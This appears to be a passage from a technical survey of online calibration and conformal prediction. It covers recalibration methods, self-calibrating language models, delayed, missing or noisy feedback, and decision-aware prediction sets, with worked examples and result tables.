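Its guarantee is a regret bound. If the outputs lie between 0.01 and 0.99, the total log loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed a and b by at most

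2(e^B + 10B) log T + 1,

where B limits the size of the parameters, √(a² + b²). For B = 2 and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.05 per round, while always saying 50% costs 0.69 per round. But even the best fixed pair can be badly calibrated, because the curve can only rise everywhere or fall everywhere. The method is also deterministic, so it cannot be calibrated on every sequence.

### Correcting forecasts by their record

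Calibeating, introduced by Foster and Hart, uses an existing forecast only to decide which past cases to compare with the new one. Gupta and Ramdas apply it to the output of online Platt scaling, which they divide into ten equal ranges. In the simpler version, called tracking, the new forecast is the frequency of the event among earlier cases in the same range. For example, if online Platt scaling gives a patient a 0.76 probability of pneumonia, but 60% of earlier patients with forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8 had it, the tracking forecast is 0.60.

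If 60% of the patients given a forecast of 0.76 are ill, the average squared error for this group is 0.24 + 0.16² = 0.266. The 0.24 comes from variation in the outcomes, and the 0.16² comes from miscalibration, which a constant forecast of 0.60 would remove. Forecasting the group's running frequency does almost as well as this constant, because the k-th case in a group adds at most 1/k to the difference in total squared error. For ten groups and 10,000 patients, the extra error is at most 0.01 per patient for any sequence of outcomes.

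This bounds squared error but does not guarantee calibration, since tracking is deterministic too. The second version, hedging, therefore runs Foster's randomized forecaster of 1999 separately within each range. Kuleshov and Ermon had already proposed the same construction for an arbitrary model. With ten ranges, its expected calibration error after T rounds is at most

0.05 + 20/√T,

even if an opponent chooses the outcomes without seeing the random draws. The bound is 0.25 after 10,000 rounds and 0.07 after a million. It holds however bad the underlying model is, but the forecasts are informative only if the model separates the cases well. When Gupta and Ramdas ran Foster's forecaster without a model on five years of hourly rain data from Pittsburgh, it forecast 35% every time after about 2,000 observations. The overall frequency of rain was about 37%.

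### Experiments with drift

In three simulations of 6,000 rounds, Gupta and Ramdas trained a model on the first 1,000 rounds and then left it unchanged. In one simulation, the frequency of the event fell steadily from 95% to 5%, while the distribution of the inputs for each outcome stayed the same. Platt scaling is ideal for this kind of drift because a change in the base rate shifts all log-odds by the same amount, which the intercept b can correct. By the end, the correct b is about −4.9, which turns an output of 0.8 into 0.03.

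In another simulation, the inputs drifted from around 0 to around 24, and the probability of the event alternated between 0.1 and 0.9 every five units. The model's training inputs were mostly between −5 and 10. Between rounds 1,500 and 2,000, the model's predictions were still good, and online Platt scaling barely changed them. Around round 3,750, the predictions were out of phase with the truth. No choice of a and b could correct this, so the method only made the predictions less confident. After round 5,500, the predictions were the opposite of the truth, and the method reversed them.

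The tests on real data used four public datasets, sorted so that the inputs drifted. For example, one task was to predict which of 12,000 bank customers, sorted roughly by age, would open a term deposit. The model was a random forest trained on the first 1,000 rows, or 626 for the smallest dataset. Averaged over 100 runs, tracking had the lowest calibration error on all four datasets. Among the methods without calibeating, online Platt scaling had the lowest.

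Sharpness measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different event frequencies. On three of the datasets, the better calibration reduced sharpness by less than 0.005, while the theorem for tracking allowed a drop of more than 0.1. Tracking also performed best on shuffled data, where the methods differed less.

Refitting Platt scaling to all past data every few hundred rows is simpler than online Platt scaling and did almost as well on the real datasets. It did much worse in further simulations, for example when the frequency of the event rose from 50% to 90%, probably because it gives old and new data equal weight. Tracking also weights all past cases equally and would adapt slowly on its own, but online Platt scaling first moves the cases into different ranges as conditions change. The version with the best results has no calibration guarantee on arbitrary sequences.

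### What a constant step guarantees

*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* describes what gradient descent with a constant step achieves for losses in general, a property it calls gradient equilibrium. The average slope of the loss, measured each round at the setting then in use, goes to zero. This gives long-run coverage for the pinball loss, and for squared error it means the forecast errors average to zero over time.

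Take a single offset θ that the method adds to every forecast f. After outcome y arrives, the offset becomes

θ + η(y − f − θ).

If the town's demand forecast is 5 megawatts too low every day and η = 0.1, the offset rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.95, and approaches 5. Each day it moves by η times the remaining error, so the errors of the corrected forecasts add up to the total movement of the offset divided by η. In this case, the sum is at most 5/0.1 = 50 megawatts, or an average of 0.05 megawatts over 1,000 days. (The update printed in the paper's introduction uses the error of the uncorrected forecast, which would let the offset grow without limit here. The later derivation is correct.)

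The forecast's bias does not have to be constant. For η up to 1, each new offset is a weighted average of the previous offset and the latest uncorrected error, so the offset stays within the range of those errors. If the uncorrected errors are at most 10 megawatts, the average error of the corrected forecasts after T days is at most 100/T, for any sequence of errors. The argument is the same as for ACI, with errors in place of misses.

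Adding an offset to a probability can push it above 1 or below 0. Clipping the published value is safe if the update uses the clipped forecast's error. Once the offset reaches 1, every clipped forecast is 1, so the error (outcome minus forecast) cannot be positive and the offset cannot rise further. Similarly, the offset cannot fall further once it reaches −1, because every clipped forecast is then 0.

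Gradient equilibrium neither implies low regret nor follows from it. To see that it does not imply low regret, suppose the outcomes are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and gradient descent forecasts them with a step size of 0.2. The average bias goes to zero, but the forecast keeps moving in response to random variation in the outcomes. Its average squared error stays about 11% above that of the best constant forecast, so regret grows in proportion to time.

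A forecaster can have zero regret and still be biased. Suppose demand alternates between 49 and 51 megawatts. The best constant forecast, 50, has an average squared error of 1. A forecaster who is 1 megawatt too high every day has the same average squared error, and therefore zero regret, but the bias never shrinks. Gradient descent with suitably decaying steps can drive both average regret and bias toward zero.

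Zero average bias is a much weaker property than calibration. Suppose the X-ray classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to half its patients, of whom 70% are ill, and 0.1 to the other half, of whom 30% are ill. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both 50%, so an offset has nothing to correct, even though every probability is off by 0.2. Platt scaling with a = 0.39 and b = 0 would fix this.

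Gradient equilibrium can detect such errors if it has more parameters. For logistic regression on chosen features, it requires the errors to be uncorrelated with each feature. If the log-odds of the model's output are one of the features, equilibrium would rule out the errors in this example, because they are strongly correlated with the log-odds. A separate offset for each group of patients would also remove the average bias within each group. Even then, the method controls only the averages it has parameters for, and opposite errors can cancel within each average.

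### A language model's check on itself

All these corrections require someone to find out what actually happened. A language model in use often receives no such information, because users rarely report whether an answer was right. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, use the model's own judgment instead. Asked whether a given answer is true or false, a model often assigns probabilities that are better calibrated than the confidence it states along with the answer. Their method, SECL, trains the stated confidence towards this self-check while the model is in use:

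1. A detector monitors the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. If entropy stays above its running average for long enough, the detector starts a burst of training on 50 questions.
2. For each of these questions, the original model rates its own answer and several alternatives as true or false. The reference is the answer's share of the total "true" probability, after a temperature adjustment. Comparing alternatives counteracts the model's tendency to agree with any answer it sees.
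3. If the stated confidence and the reference differ by more than one step on a ten-step scale, SECL trains the model towards a target between them. The target is half of the difference away, or 0.075 if that is less. With a stated confidence of 0.90 and a reference of 0.30, the target is 0.825.

The training changes only a small set of added weights, about 0.01% to 0.02% of the model's size, and these changes accumulate over the whole stream. Hedna and colleagues tested four small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions in four blocks: grade-school mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. The table gives the expected calibration error:

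| Model | Stated confidence | Self-check | SECL | SECL, blocks in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.189 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.149 |
| Phi 3.5 (3.8B) | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.173 |

In the original order, SECL was better calibrated than the self-check it learned from, although it trained on only 6% to 26% of the questions. The last column shows that the result depends on the order of the blocks. For the larger Llama model, reversing them raised the share of questions used for training from 13% to 63% and more than doubled the calibration error. On a stream twice as long, Phi's calibration error was higher with SECL (0.259) than without any training (0.192).

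The better-calibrated confidence was also not very informative. On Phi, the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 60% to 52%, where guessing would give 50%. A constant confidence equal to Phi's overall accuracy would have had an average squared error of 0.223, compared with 0.251 for SECL. A constant set the same way for each of the other models would have been slightly better than SECL on Gemma and slightly worse on the two Llama models. However, setting the constant requires knowing the model's accuracy, and SECL can be used without knowing it.

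### A scored record in the prompt

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tells a model about its past errors without changing its weights. The model first plays a game of 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, stating a confidence c with each answer. With four choices, a right answer scores 30 × log₂(4c) and a wrong one 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3). A confidence of 90% therefore gains 55 points if the answer is right and loses 87 if it is wrong, while 99% gains 60 or loses 187. A model that is right 70% of the time averages 19 points per question if it states 70% confidence, 13 if it states 90%, and −14 if it states 99%.

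The prompt for every later question then starts with the record of the game. For each round, the record lists the model's answer and confidence, the correct answer, the score, the running accuracy and whether the model is currently overconfident. The prompt ends with an instruction to think step by step. Fang and colleagues tested the two parts separately on academic questions, trivia and grade-school mathematics, with 500 questions per test and five repetitions. The average calibration errors were:

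| Model | Plain prompt | Record only | Step by step only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.534 | 0.474 | 0.231 | 0.176 |
| o3-mini | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.105 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.452 | 0.412 | 0.151 | 0.118 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.159 | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| Average | 0.311 | 0.279 | 0.166 | 0.130 |

Most of the improvement comes from the step-by-step instruction, which raised average accuracy from 64% to 78% and so reduced overconfidence, because more of the confident answers were right. The record itself accounts for the smaller drop from 0.166 to 0.130 and does not improve accuracy.

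The scoring rule seems to matter little. Fang and colleagues also tried a rule that adds or subtracts c − ¼, and calibration error rose by only 0.011 on average. Under this rule, a model that is right 70% of the time maximizes its score by claiming the highest confidence allowed, so the rule does not reward honesty, although they describe it that way. Since a record scored this way worked almost as well, the model probably responds more to the listed mistakes and the overconfidence labels than to the incentive. Ten rounds often worked as well as 50, and 100 rounds worsened LLaMA's calibration on the academic questions.

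### When the reference is wrong

Neither SECL nor REHEARSE learns from the answers the model gives in use. SECL uses no real outcomes. REHEARSE uses only the outcomes of a quiz given before deployment, and that record then stays fixed.

The error in a stated confidence has two parts, the gap between the confidence and the reference and the gap between the reference and the truth. Feedback from a self-check can remove only the first. If the self-check averages 70% and 55% of the answers are right, a loop that matches it perfectly leaves the model 15 points overconfident, and more questions will not reveal the error. SECL's detector doesn't help, because it reacts only to a rise in entropy. If a tax rule changes and the model keeps giving the old answer with the same certainty, the entropy does not change and no training starts. Even if training did start, the self-check would still rate the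 old answer as true.

Hedna and colleagues also tested a different reference, replacing the self-check with the agreement among ten sampled answers and keeping everything else the same. The calibration error of Llama 3.2 rose to 0.432, compared with 0.170 without any training. They attribute this to models repeating the same answer whether it is right or wrong. However, agreement used directly as a confidence had an error of only 0.093, so a reference that looks acceptable on its own can still make calibration much worse when used as a training target.

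Checking whether a reference is good enough requires labelled questions. For another model, Qwen 2.5, the self-check had a calibration error of at least 0.257, compared with 0.247 for the stated confidence, so it was not a useful reference. SECL's temperature also depended on labels, because it was set for each model to the tested value with the lowest calibration error. For Llama 3.2, the self-check's error ranged from 0.065 to 0.247 depending on the temperature.

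Real outcomes can also worsen calibration if they come from different questions. With a plain prompt, gpt-oss-20B was almost perfectly calibrated on grade-school mathematics, with a calibration error of 0.011. Adding only the record of the misconceptions quiz to the prompt raised the error to 0.049.

A self-check may be more useful as the raw input to recalibration than as its target. When Hedna and colleagues used labelled answers to fit a temperature to the self-check, its calibration error was lower than SECL's on three of the four models. On Llama 3.2, the error was 0.029, compared with 0.050 for SECL, and a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 59%. They fitted this correction only once, but online Platt scaling could update a similar one as each graded answer arrives.

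## Late, missing and wrong feedback, 2025 to 2026

Outcomes can arrive late, never arrive or be wrong. A hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy result, lose touch with a patient or record the wrong diagnosis. Late outcomes can make a feedback loop oscillate, but coverage still meets its target in the long run. Missing or wrong outcomes can keep the true coverage off target permanently, even though the recorded miss rate stays on target.

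### Overshoot from late outcomes

Suppose each outcome arrives d rounds late, where d = 0 means that it arrives before the next prediction. Let x_t be the amount by which ACI's level is too high in round t, and let c again be the slope of the miss-rate curve at the right level. The outcome that arrives in round t belongs to a set issued d rounds earlier, which missed with probability α + c·x_(t−d). On average, the error therefore follows

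x_(t+1) = x_t − k·x_(t−d), where k = cγ.

For a threshold, η and the density of scores again replace γ and c. *PipeMare* (2019), which presents a method for training neural networks on several processors, shows that gradient descent with stale gradients follows the same recursion. In that case, k is the step size times the curvature of the loss.

Suppose a system corrects its level once a week from thousands of outcomes, so that chance hardly matters, with c = 1 and γ = 1. Without delay, one correction moves the level from 0.12 to the correct value of 0.10. If each week's results arrive a week late, the weekly levels are 0.12, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, and the cycle repeats forever. The level is correct in the third week, but the next correction responds to the second week's excess misses and pushes it too low.

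To find the limit of stability in general, one can substitute x_t = z^t, which gives z^d(1 − z) = k. The error dies out if every solution z lies inside the unit circle of the complex plane. At the limit, a solution lies on the circle at some angle θ. The factor 1 − z then has length 2·sin(θ/2) and angle θ/2 − π/2, and multiplying by z^d adds dθ to the angle. Since k is a positive number, the total angle must be zero, so θ = π/(2d + 1). The loop is therefore stable only if k is positive and below

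2·sin(π/(2(2d + 1))).

Kaewong, Lenbury and Niamsup cite a more general theorem from earlier work that contains this formula. An equivalent version with a cosine is older, and Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, credits it to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. Overshoot starts well below the limit, once k exceeds the largest value that z^d(1 − z) takes for z between 0 and 1:

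| Delay in rounds | Overshoot starts at k | Stability limit for k | Period of the swings at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 rounds |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 rounds |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.149 | 42 rounds |
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.0156 | 402 rounds |

With up-to-date calibration scores, c is 1, so ACI remains stable for delays of up to 313 rounds with γ = 0.005, but only up to 30 with γ = 0.05. A steeper miss-rate curve also lowers the limit. If exponentially distributed errors have doubled in size since calibration, c is 5 near the right level, and even ACI with γ = 0.005 becomes unstable beyond 62 rounds.

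Above the limit, the swings grow, as they do without delay when cγ exceeds 2, but long-run coverage still survives. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, prove that if scores lie between 0 and B and no outcome is more than d rounds late, the miss rate after T rounds differs from its target by at most

B/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T.

To see why, suppose we add the pending corrections to the current threshold. This adjusted threshold moves by η(err_t − α) in every round, so its total movement includes every miss, even those not yet reported. It differs from the actual threshold by less than ηd. Once it exceeds B + ηd, the actual threshold is above every score and no set can miss, so the adjusted threshold must fall. The same reasoning bounds it from below.

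The loop can work without advance information about the delays. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) gives a coverage result for outcomes that arrive late and in groups, as long as the total weight of unprocessed predictions stays bounded. The system must store each prediction set so it can compare a late outcome with the set it issued at the time rather than its current one.

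### One loop for each step of delay

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a different update. When a forecast targets the outcome τ rounds ahead, they set

α_(t+τ) = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

With τ = 1, this is ordinary ACI. With τ = 10, it is ten separate ACI loops, where one sets the level for days 1, 11, 21 and so on, another for days 2, 12, 22, and likewise for the rest. Each loop receives the outcome of its last forecast before it makes the next one, so it has no internal delay and remains stable for cγ up to 2, however large τ is.

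But each loop is updated on only one outcome in ten. At γ = 0.005, halving an error in the level takes 138 updates, which is 1,380 rounds. A single loop with the same delay takes about 140 rounds. Making the step size ten times larger would make the separate loops as fast as the single loop, but it would raise the standard deviation of their levels from 0.015 to 0.048. Separate loops are therefore most useful when the delay or the step size would make a single loop unstable.

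The coverage bounds differ in the same way. If all τ loops start at level α_1, the miss rate differs from its target by at most

τ(max(α_1, 1 − α_1)/γ + 1)/T.

For α_1 = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and τ = 10, this bound is 1,810/T, or 18 percentage points after 10,000 rounds. Wang and Simeone's bound for a single loop with the same delay, step size 0.005 and scores between 0 and 1 is 2.1 points. Delay is a multiplier in the first bound but only an added term in the second. Separate loops also produce more misses after a lasting change of conditions, because each must adjust to the new level separately. If exponentially distributed errors double, a single loop settles after a net excess of 18 misses, while ten loops need 180 in total.

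Delay unavoidably causes some slowdown if the aim is to learn as fast as possible. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) proves that, for a large family of gradient methods, the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the delay. This slowdown often matters little for a conformal loop, because single outcomes are noisy enough to require step sizes far below the stability limit anyway.

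El Halabi and Brandt also extend the 2021 bound on miss probability in a changing environment to cover delayed feedback. They replace the rate of change in the old bound with the average change in the right level over a delay of τ rounds. If the right level moves by 0.05 once every 4,000 rounds, the step size that minimizes the bound rises from 0.005 without delay to 0.016 with a delay of 10 rounds.

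### Delay compared with memory

An outcome that arrives ten rounds late is still informative if conditions last for hundreds of rounds, but not if they change every few rounds. El Halabi and Brandt therefore divide the delay τ by the memory length L, the number of rounds it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to 1/e (about 37%). In an AR(1) process, where each error is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus noise, L is 19.5 rounds if the multiple is 0.95 and 99.5 rounds if it is 0.99.

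Their simulations generated forecast errors directly, usually over 7,000 rounds, with delays from 1 to 40 and a 90% target. They measured performance with the interval score, which is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance of any miss, so lower is better. For each delay, they picked a step size with a nearly minimal score, preferring those whose intervals covered at least 89% of outcomes. The results therefore describe a well-tuned loop, and a user would have to choose the step size without this hindsight.

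With independent normal errors, delay had no effect, and a larger step size only made the score worse, from 4.15 at γ = 0.001 to 4.43 at γ = 0.128. With AR(1) errors, feedback helped as long as the delay τ was shorter than the memory length L. At a factor of 0.99 and τ = 1, the score was about 2.3, though coverage in this region was only 83% to 86%. Once the delay reached the memory length, the advantage disappeared and the best step size fell sharply, often to the smallest one tested. Comparing results at equal τ/L instead of equal τ reduced the spread between processes with different memory lengths by 79%.

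The ratio was less informative for other kinds of dependence. The spread fell by 46% in GARCH simulations, where the size of the errors persists but their sign is unpredictable. In Markov-switching simulations, where errors switch at random between two regimes, it fell by 9% when the regimes differed in mean, 27% when they differed in variance and 10% when they differed in both.

The ratio was a better guide to whether dividing each error by the current volatility would help. In the GARCH simulations, this scaling generally narrowed the intervals or reduced the penalty for misses when the delay was shorter than the memory. It worsened the score at longer delays, when volatility on the day of the forecast was a poor guide to volatility on the target day. When El Halabi and Brandt instead used the target day's true volatility, which no forecaster could know, the score at a delay of three times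 the memory length was about 20% lower than without scaling.

After abrupt shifts, longer delays generally made coverage drop further, but recovery did not always take longer. When the mean error jumped by four standard deviations, coverage took 131 rounds to recover at τ = 5 and 114 at τ = 40, possibly because the step size chosen for the longer delay was larger.

### Outcomes that never arrive

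Suppose the factory runs on half of all days. Forecast errors are spread evenly between 0 and 20 megawatts on those days and between 0 and 10 on the other, quiet days. If the meter reports 90% of the quiet days but only 10% of the factory days, a loop that skips missing outcomes settles near a threshold of 9.5 megawatts. It then misses 10% of the reported outcomes but 29% of all outcomes, because it misses more than half of those on factory days.

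Dividing each update by the probability of observing that outcome again corrects the problem, as in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*. A report from a factory day then counts nine times as much as one from a quiet day, and the threshold settles near 16 megawatts, where the overall miss rate is 10%. That paper's method also reweights the calibration scores, since they come from the same incomplete record. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) combines long-run coverage under intermittent feedback with prior knowledge about the threshold and regret that grows more slowly than T.

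If every outcome arrives with probability p, the expected miss rate is within B/(ηT) + 1/(pT) of its target. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) notes that the probability can also vary with past data. The bound then depends on the lowest probability. The system needs these probabilities as inputs, and they must stay above zero. Given the information the system already has, whether an outcome arrives must also not depend on whether the prediction set missed it.

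Data cannot confirm that last condition, because if the meter fails exactly when demand is extreme, the worst misses go unrecorded. Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, prove that observed data alone cannot determine coverage on the unrevealed rounds. Their long-run guarantee assumes that outcomes are missing completely at random and that the calibration data meet a further condition. Their method makes up for scarce feedback by using the outcomes of similar units, such as US share returns that are already known when the Tokyo market opens. In their experiments, this helped most when few of the target's own outcomes were revealed.

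A decision can also determine which outcome is observed. For example, a hospital may want intervals for how every patient would respond to a drug, but it sees the responses of only those who receive it. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) simulated 20,000 rounds of such a problem. ACI's coverage of the recorded outcomes stayed almost exactly on target, but its coverage of all potential outcomes moved further from the target as the simulated shift grew. Dividing each recorded miss by the probability of the chosen action kept coverage of all potential outcomes close to that of an ideal method. This correction works only if the probabilities are known and no unrecorded factor influences both the choice and the outcome.

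### Paying for labels

Some systems never learn whether their predictions were right, but can ask an expert instead of predicting. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse and co-authors require the system to either issue a prediction set or query the correct label in each round. Their method, OCPQ, queries at random with a fixed probability ε, regardless of its threshold, so becoming too cautious cannot stop it from getting labels.

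OCPQ chooses among a fixed list of thresholds m from 0 to 1, where 0 admits only the most probable label and 1 admits every label. A threshold earns a reward of 1 − m(1 − β) if its set contains the correct label and 0 otherwise, so the full set always earns β. A query also earns 0. After each round, the method updates its running estimate of every threshold's total reward:

- without a query, it adds 1;
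- after a query, it adds 1 − (1 − R)/ε, where R is the reward the threshold would have earned.

The amount added equals R on average, even though the method receives R only when it queries. It then picks thresholds at random, giving exponentially more weight to those with higher estimated totals.

For M thresholds and ε = T^(−1/3), the expected regret is at most T^(2/3) × (2√(ln M) + 1), and no method can improve on the T^(2/3) rate. Coverage follows in two steps. Always issuing the full set would earn βT, so the method earns at least βT minus its regret. A round earns at most 1, and only if the set contains the label, so at least that many rounds are covered. Expected coverage is therefore at least

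β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3),

even though queries count as misses. With 32 thresholds and β = 0.9, the method queries about 460 of 10,000 labels and guarantees 68% coverage. Over a million rounds, it queries 1% and guarantees 85%.

In one experiment, a classifier assigned language-model prompts to 14 categories, one safe and 13 harmful. It was right on 79% of ordinary prompts but only 59% of prompts that adversaries had rewritten. On the rewritten prompts with β = 0.75, increasing the number of thresholds from 8 to 64 cut the average set from 5.75 labels to 2.99 and coverage from 78% to 72%. ACI, which received every label, produced smaller sets at comparable coverage, but the gap was modest given that OCPQ received only about 5% of them. The guarantee assumes that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, so it does not cover users who change their prompts in response to the system's earlier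 decisions.

### A limited number of cases to follow

A clinic may have enough staff to follow only K patients at a time. Wang and Simeone study this constraint when outcomes arrive up to d rounds late. If K is at least d + 1, the clinic can follow every patient. If K is smaller, following only the latest K patients captures only the outcomes that arrive quickly, which may be too rare to be useful.

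Their method instead draws a random follow-up time for each new case. If a place is free, it follows the case until the outcome arrives or the time runs out, and divides the update by the probability of following a case for that long. For arbitrary delays, the best design under their bound follows each case for the full d rounds with a fixed probability and otherwise not at all. With K = 4 and d = 100, that probability can be at most 4% to keep the expected load from exceeding four cases. The method keeps the average load below K because outcomes lost when all places are full can still bias the result.

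The expected gap between the miss rate and its target then shrinks at the rate

(d/T)^(K/(K+1)).

For d = 100 and T = 20,000, this is 0.071 with one place, 0.014 with four and 0.005 without a limit. The full bound multiplies the first two figures by about 6.4 and adds B/(ηT). A number of places proportional to ln(T/d), which can be far smaller than d, is enough to match the unlimited rate. The system must be given an upper limit on the delay. If delays are independent draws from a known distribution, a different design achieves a rate that depends on the average delay instead of the maximum.

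Wang and Simeone's results also apply to losses between 0 and 1 other than plain misses, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that a predicted outline leaves out. One test set a 10% target for this share, with an average delay of 32 rounds. When the system followed only the latest case, its outlines left out nearly the whole tumour, because almost no outcomes arrived to correct the initial threshold. Following the latest K cases reached the target only when K was at least eight. The new method came closer to the target as K grew, and with K at 32 its outlines were as small as those of a system with no limit on K.

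In an image-classification test with four places, long runs of similar delays raised the loss of the design that assumes independent delays to almost twice its 2% target. The design for arbitrary delays stayed close to the target but produced larger prediction sets.

### Wrong labels

Suppose that with probability ε, an annotator replaces the correct label with one drawn at random from all the classes. If a prediction set contains a share s of the classes, the random label falls outside it with probability 1 − s. For a true miss rate m, the loop observes a miss rate of

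(1 − ε)m + ε(1 − s).

Feedback drives this observed rate to α, so the true miss rate is too low by ε/(1 − ε) × (1 − α − s), where s is now the average share of the classes in the set. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (Xi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives this gap. With 5% noise, a 10% target and sets of 5 labels out of 100, the true miss rate is 5.5%. The sets are too large because misses on wrong labels raise the threshold. At this target, noise causes too many misses only if the average set contains more than 90% of the classes.

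If 15% of labels are replaced at random, those labels alone will push the miss rate above 10% unless the prediction sets contain at least a third of all classes. When Xi and colleagues added this much noise to CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, ACI's average set grew to 37 labels.

Their correction subtracts the misses that random labels should cause. It replaces err_t in the threshold update with

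(observed miss − ε(1 − s))/(1 − ε),

whose average is the true miss rate. With 5% noise and a set of 5 labels out of 100, an observed miss counts as 1.003 and a covered round as −0.05. Each covered round therefore lowers the threshold by 0.15η instead of 0.1η. The price is a coverage gap that provably shrinks like 1/√T, instead of 1/T with correct labels.

Xi and colleagues also tested the correction on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For each collection, they used both constant and decaying steps. The table gives some of their results for a 10% target, averaged over four score functions:

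| Data and noise | Coverage gap without, with correction | Average set size without, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 5%, constant steps | 3.9, 0.4 points | 11.9, 7.8 labels |
| CIFAR-100, 15%, constant steps | 8.0, 0.5 points | 37.0, 9.4 labels |
| ImageNet, 15%, decaying steps | 8.4, 0.2 points | 171.2, 13.1 labels |

The noise in these experiments was artificial and matched the assumptions exactly. The correction requires the noise rate and the pattern of mistakes. If the true rate is 5% but engineers assume 10%, prediction sets containing 5 of 100 possible labels miss the correct label 14.5% of the time instead of 10%. Underestimating the rate is safer because some of the excess coverage remains. Xi and colleagues report that the correction still helps when they estimate the rate from data.

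Real annotators also tend to confuse similar classes, and a wrong label from a similar class is often in the prediction set. If every wrong label were in the set, 5% noise would raise the true miss rate to only 10.5% without the correction, but to 15% with it, because the correction subtracts misses that never occurred.

Errors in the miss signal can do more damage than errors in the label. A full set contains even a wrong label, so label noise cannot drive the threshold up forever. But if a faulty connection reverses 20% of the reports on whether a set missed, the loop receives a 20% miss rate even when every set contains all outcomes, and the threshold rises without limit. This breaks the step in ACI's proof that relies on full sets never missing. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) allows arbitrary reversals, including deliberate ones.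 One remedy uses the threshold to filter out false reports, since a reported miss by a set that contains everything must be wrong. The other compensates for the effect of the false reports. On real datasets, the paper reports coverage much closer to the target and significantly smaller sets than with standard methods.

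## Acting on recalibrated confidence, 2025 to 2026

Correct average coverage does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose storms hit a harbour on one day in ten. A forecaster whose prediction set is always "no storm" has 90% coverage but misses every storm. Another forecaster issues an empty set every tenth day and predicts the weather correctly on all the others, which also gives 90% coverage.

Acting directly on stated probabilities is risky too. In *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, Wang, Zhou and Dobriban consider a storm that would cause damage of 1 and a barrier that prevents it at a cost of 0.10. Raising the barrier is worthwhile if the probability of a storm is above 0.10. They measure loss as the excess cost over the best action in hindsight, in units of the barrier's cost, so an unnecessary barrier has a loss of 1 and a storm without a barrier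 has a loss of 9. If the forecast is 0.15 but the true probability is 0.05, acting on the forecast means raising the barrier, which has an expected loss of 0.95, compared with 0.45 for doing nothing. The same ten-point error would be harmless if the forecast were 0.40 and the true probability 0.30, because raising the barrier is the better choice at both probabilities.

### Choosing sets for the decision

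Their method, decision-aware online conformal prediction (DCP), uses one feedback loop for coverage and another for the probability of outcomes outside the set. The score of an outcome is 1 minus its predicted probability. With a 90% coverage target, each round goes as follows:

1. Form several candidate sets. Each takes its threshold from the past scores at a different level, and the method adds the same offset to every threshold.
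2. For each candidate, estimate the probability of every outcome outside the set, by adding a learned correction to the model's probability.
3. For each candidate, find the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss. The worst case gives outcomes outside the set at most their estimated probabilities and puts the rest on the most costly outcome inside.
4. Choose the candidate whose action has the lowest expected loss under the model's probabilities, and take that action.
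5. When the outcome arrives, raise the offset by 0.9η after a miss or lower it by 0.1η otherwise. Also adjust each correction so that the corrected estimate moves towards the frequency with which that outcome occurs outside that candidate set.

A second version chooses the candidate by the worst-case loss from step 3. The full method runs both versions and picks one of their actions at random, favouring the version with lower past losses.

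Suppose the forecast is 0.15 every day, but storms occur on only 5% of days. For the set "no storm", the correction drifts to −0.10, so the estimated probability of a storm falls to 0.05. Leaving the barrier down then has a worst-case expected loss of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, compared with 1 for raising it. Without the correction, the loss from leaving it down would appear to be 1.35, so the barrier would go up.

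The method can choose any level without losing long-run coverage. The offset equals η times the surplus of misses, and an offset above 1 admits every outcome, so ACI's telescoping proof applies. If several levels lead to equally good actions, the method picks the one that brings coverage closer to its target, so it can often correct coverage without changing the decision.

In other cases, the coverage requirement makes decisions worse. Wang, Zhou and Dobriban give an example with three outcomes that have known probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%. One action loses 2 if the second outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.20. A cautious action always loses 1. The method adds outcomes to its sets in order of probability, and any set without the second outcome misses at least 15% of the time. To reach 90% coverage, the method must include the second outcome in at least a third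 of rounds. In those rounds, the worst-case rule picks the cautious action, which adds at least 0.27 to the average loss even though the probabilities are correct.

### Four decision problems

Wang, Zhou and Dobriban tested the method on four decisions:

- whether to cut electricity use in South Australia before a possible price spike;
- whether to flag a consumer complaint for review because the company may end up paying compensation;
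- which of four air-quality warnings to issue in Beijing six hours ahead;
- which of four measures, up to full evacuation, to take against flooding of the Mississippi at St. Louis.

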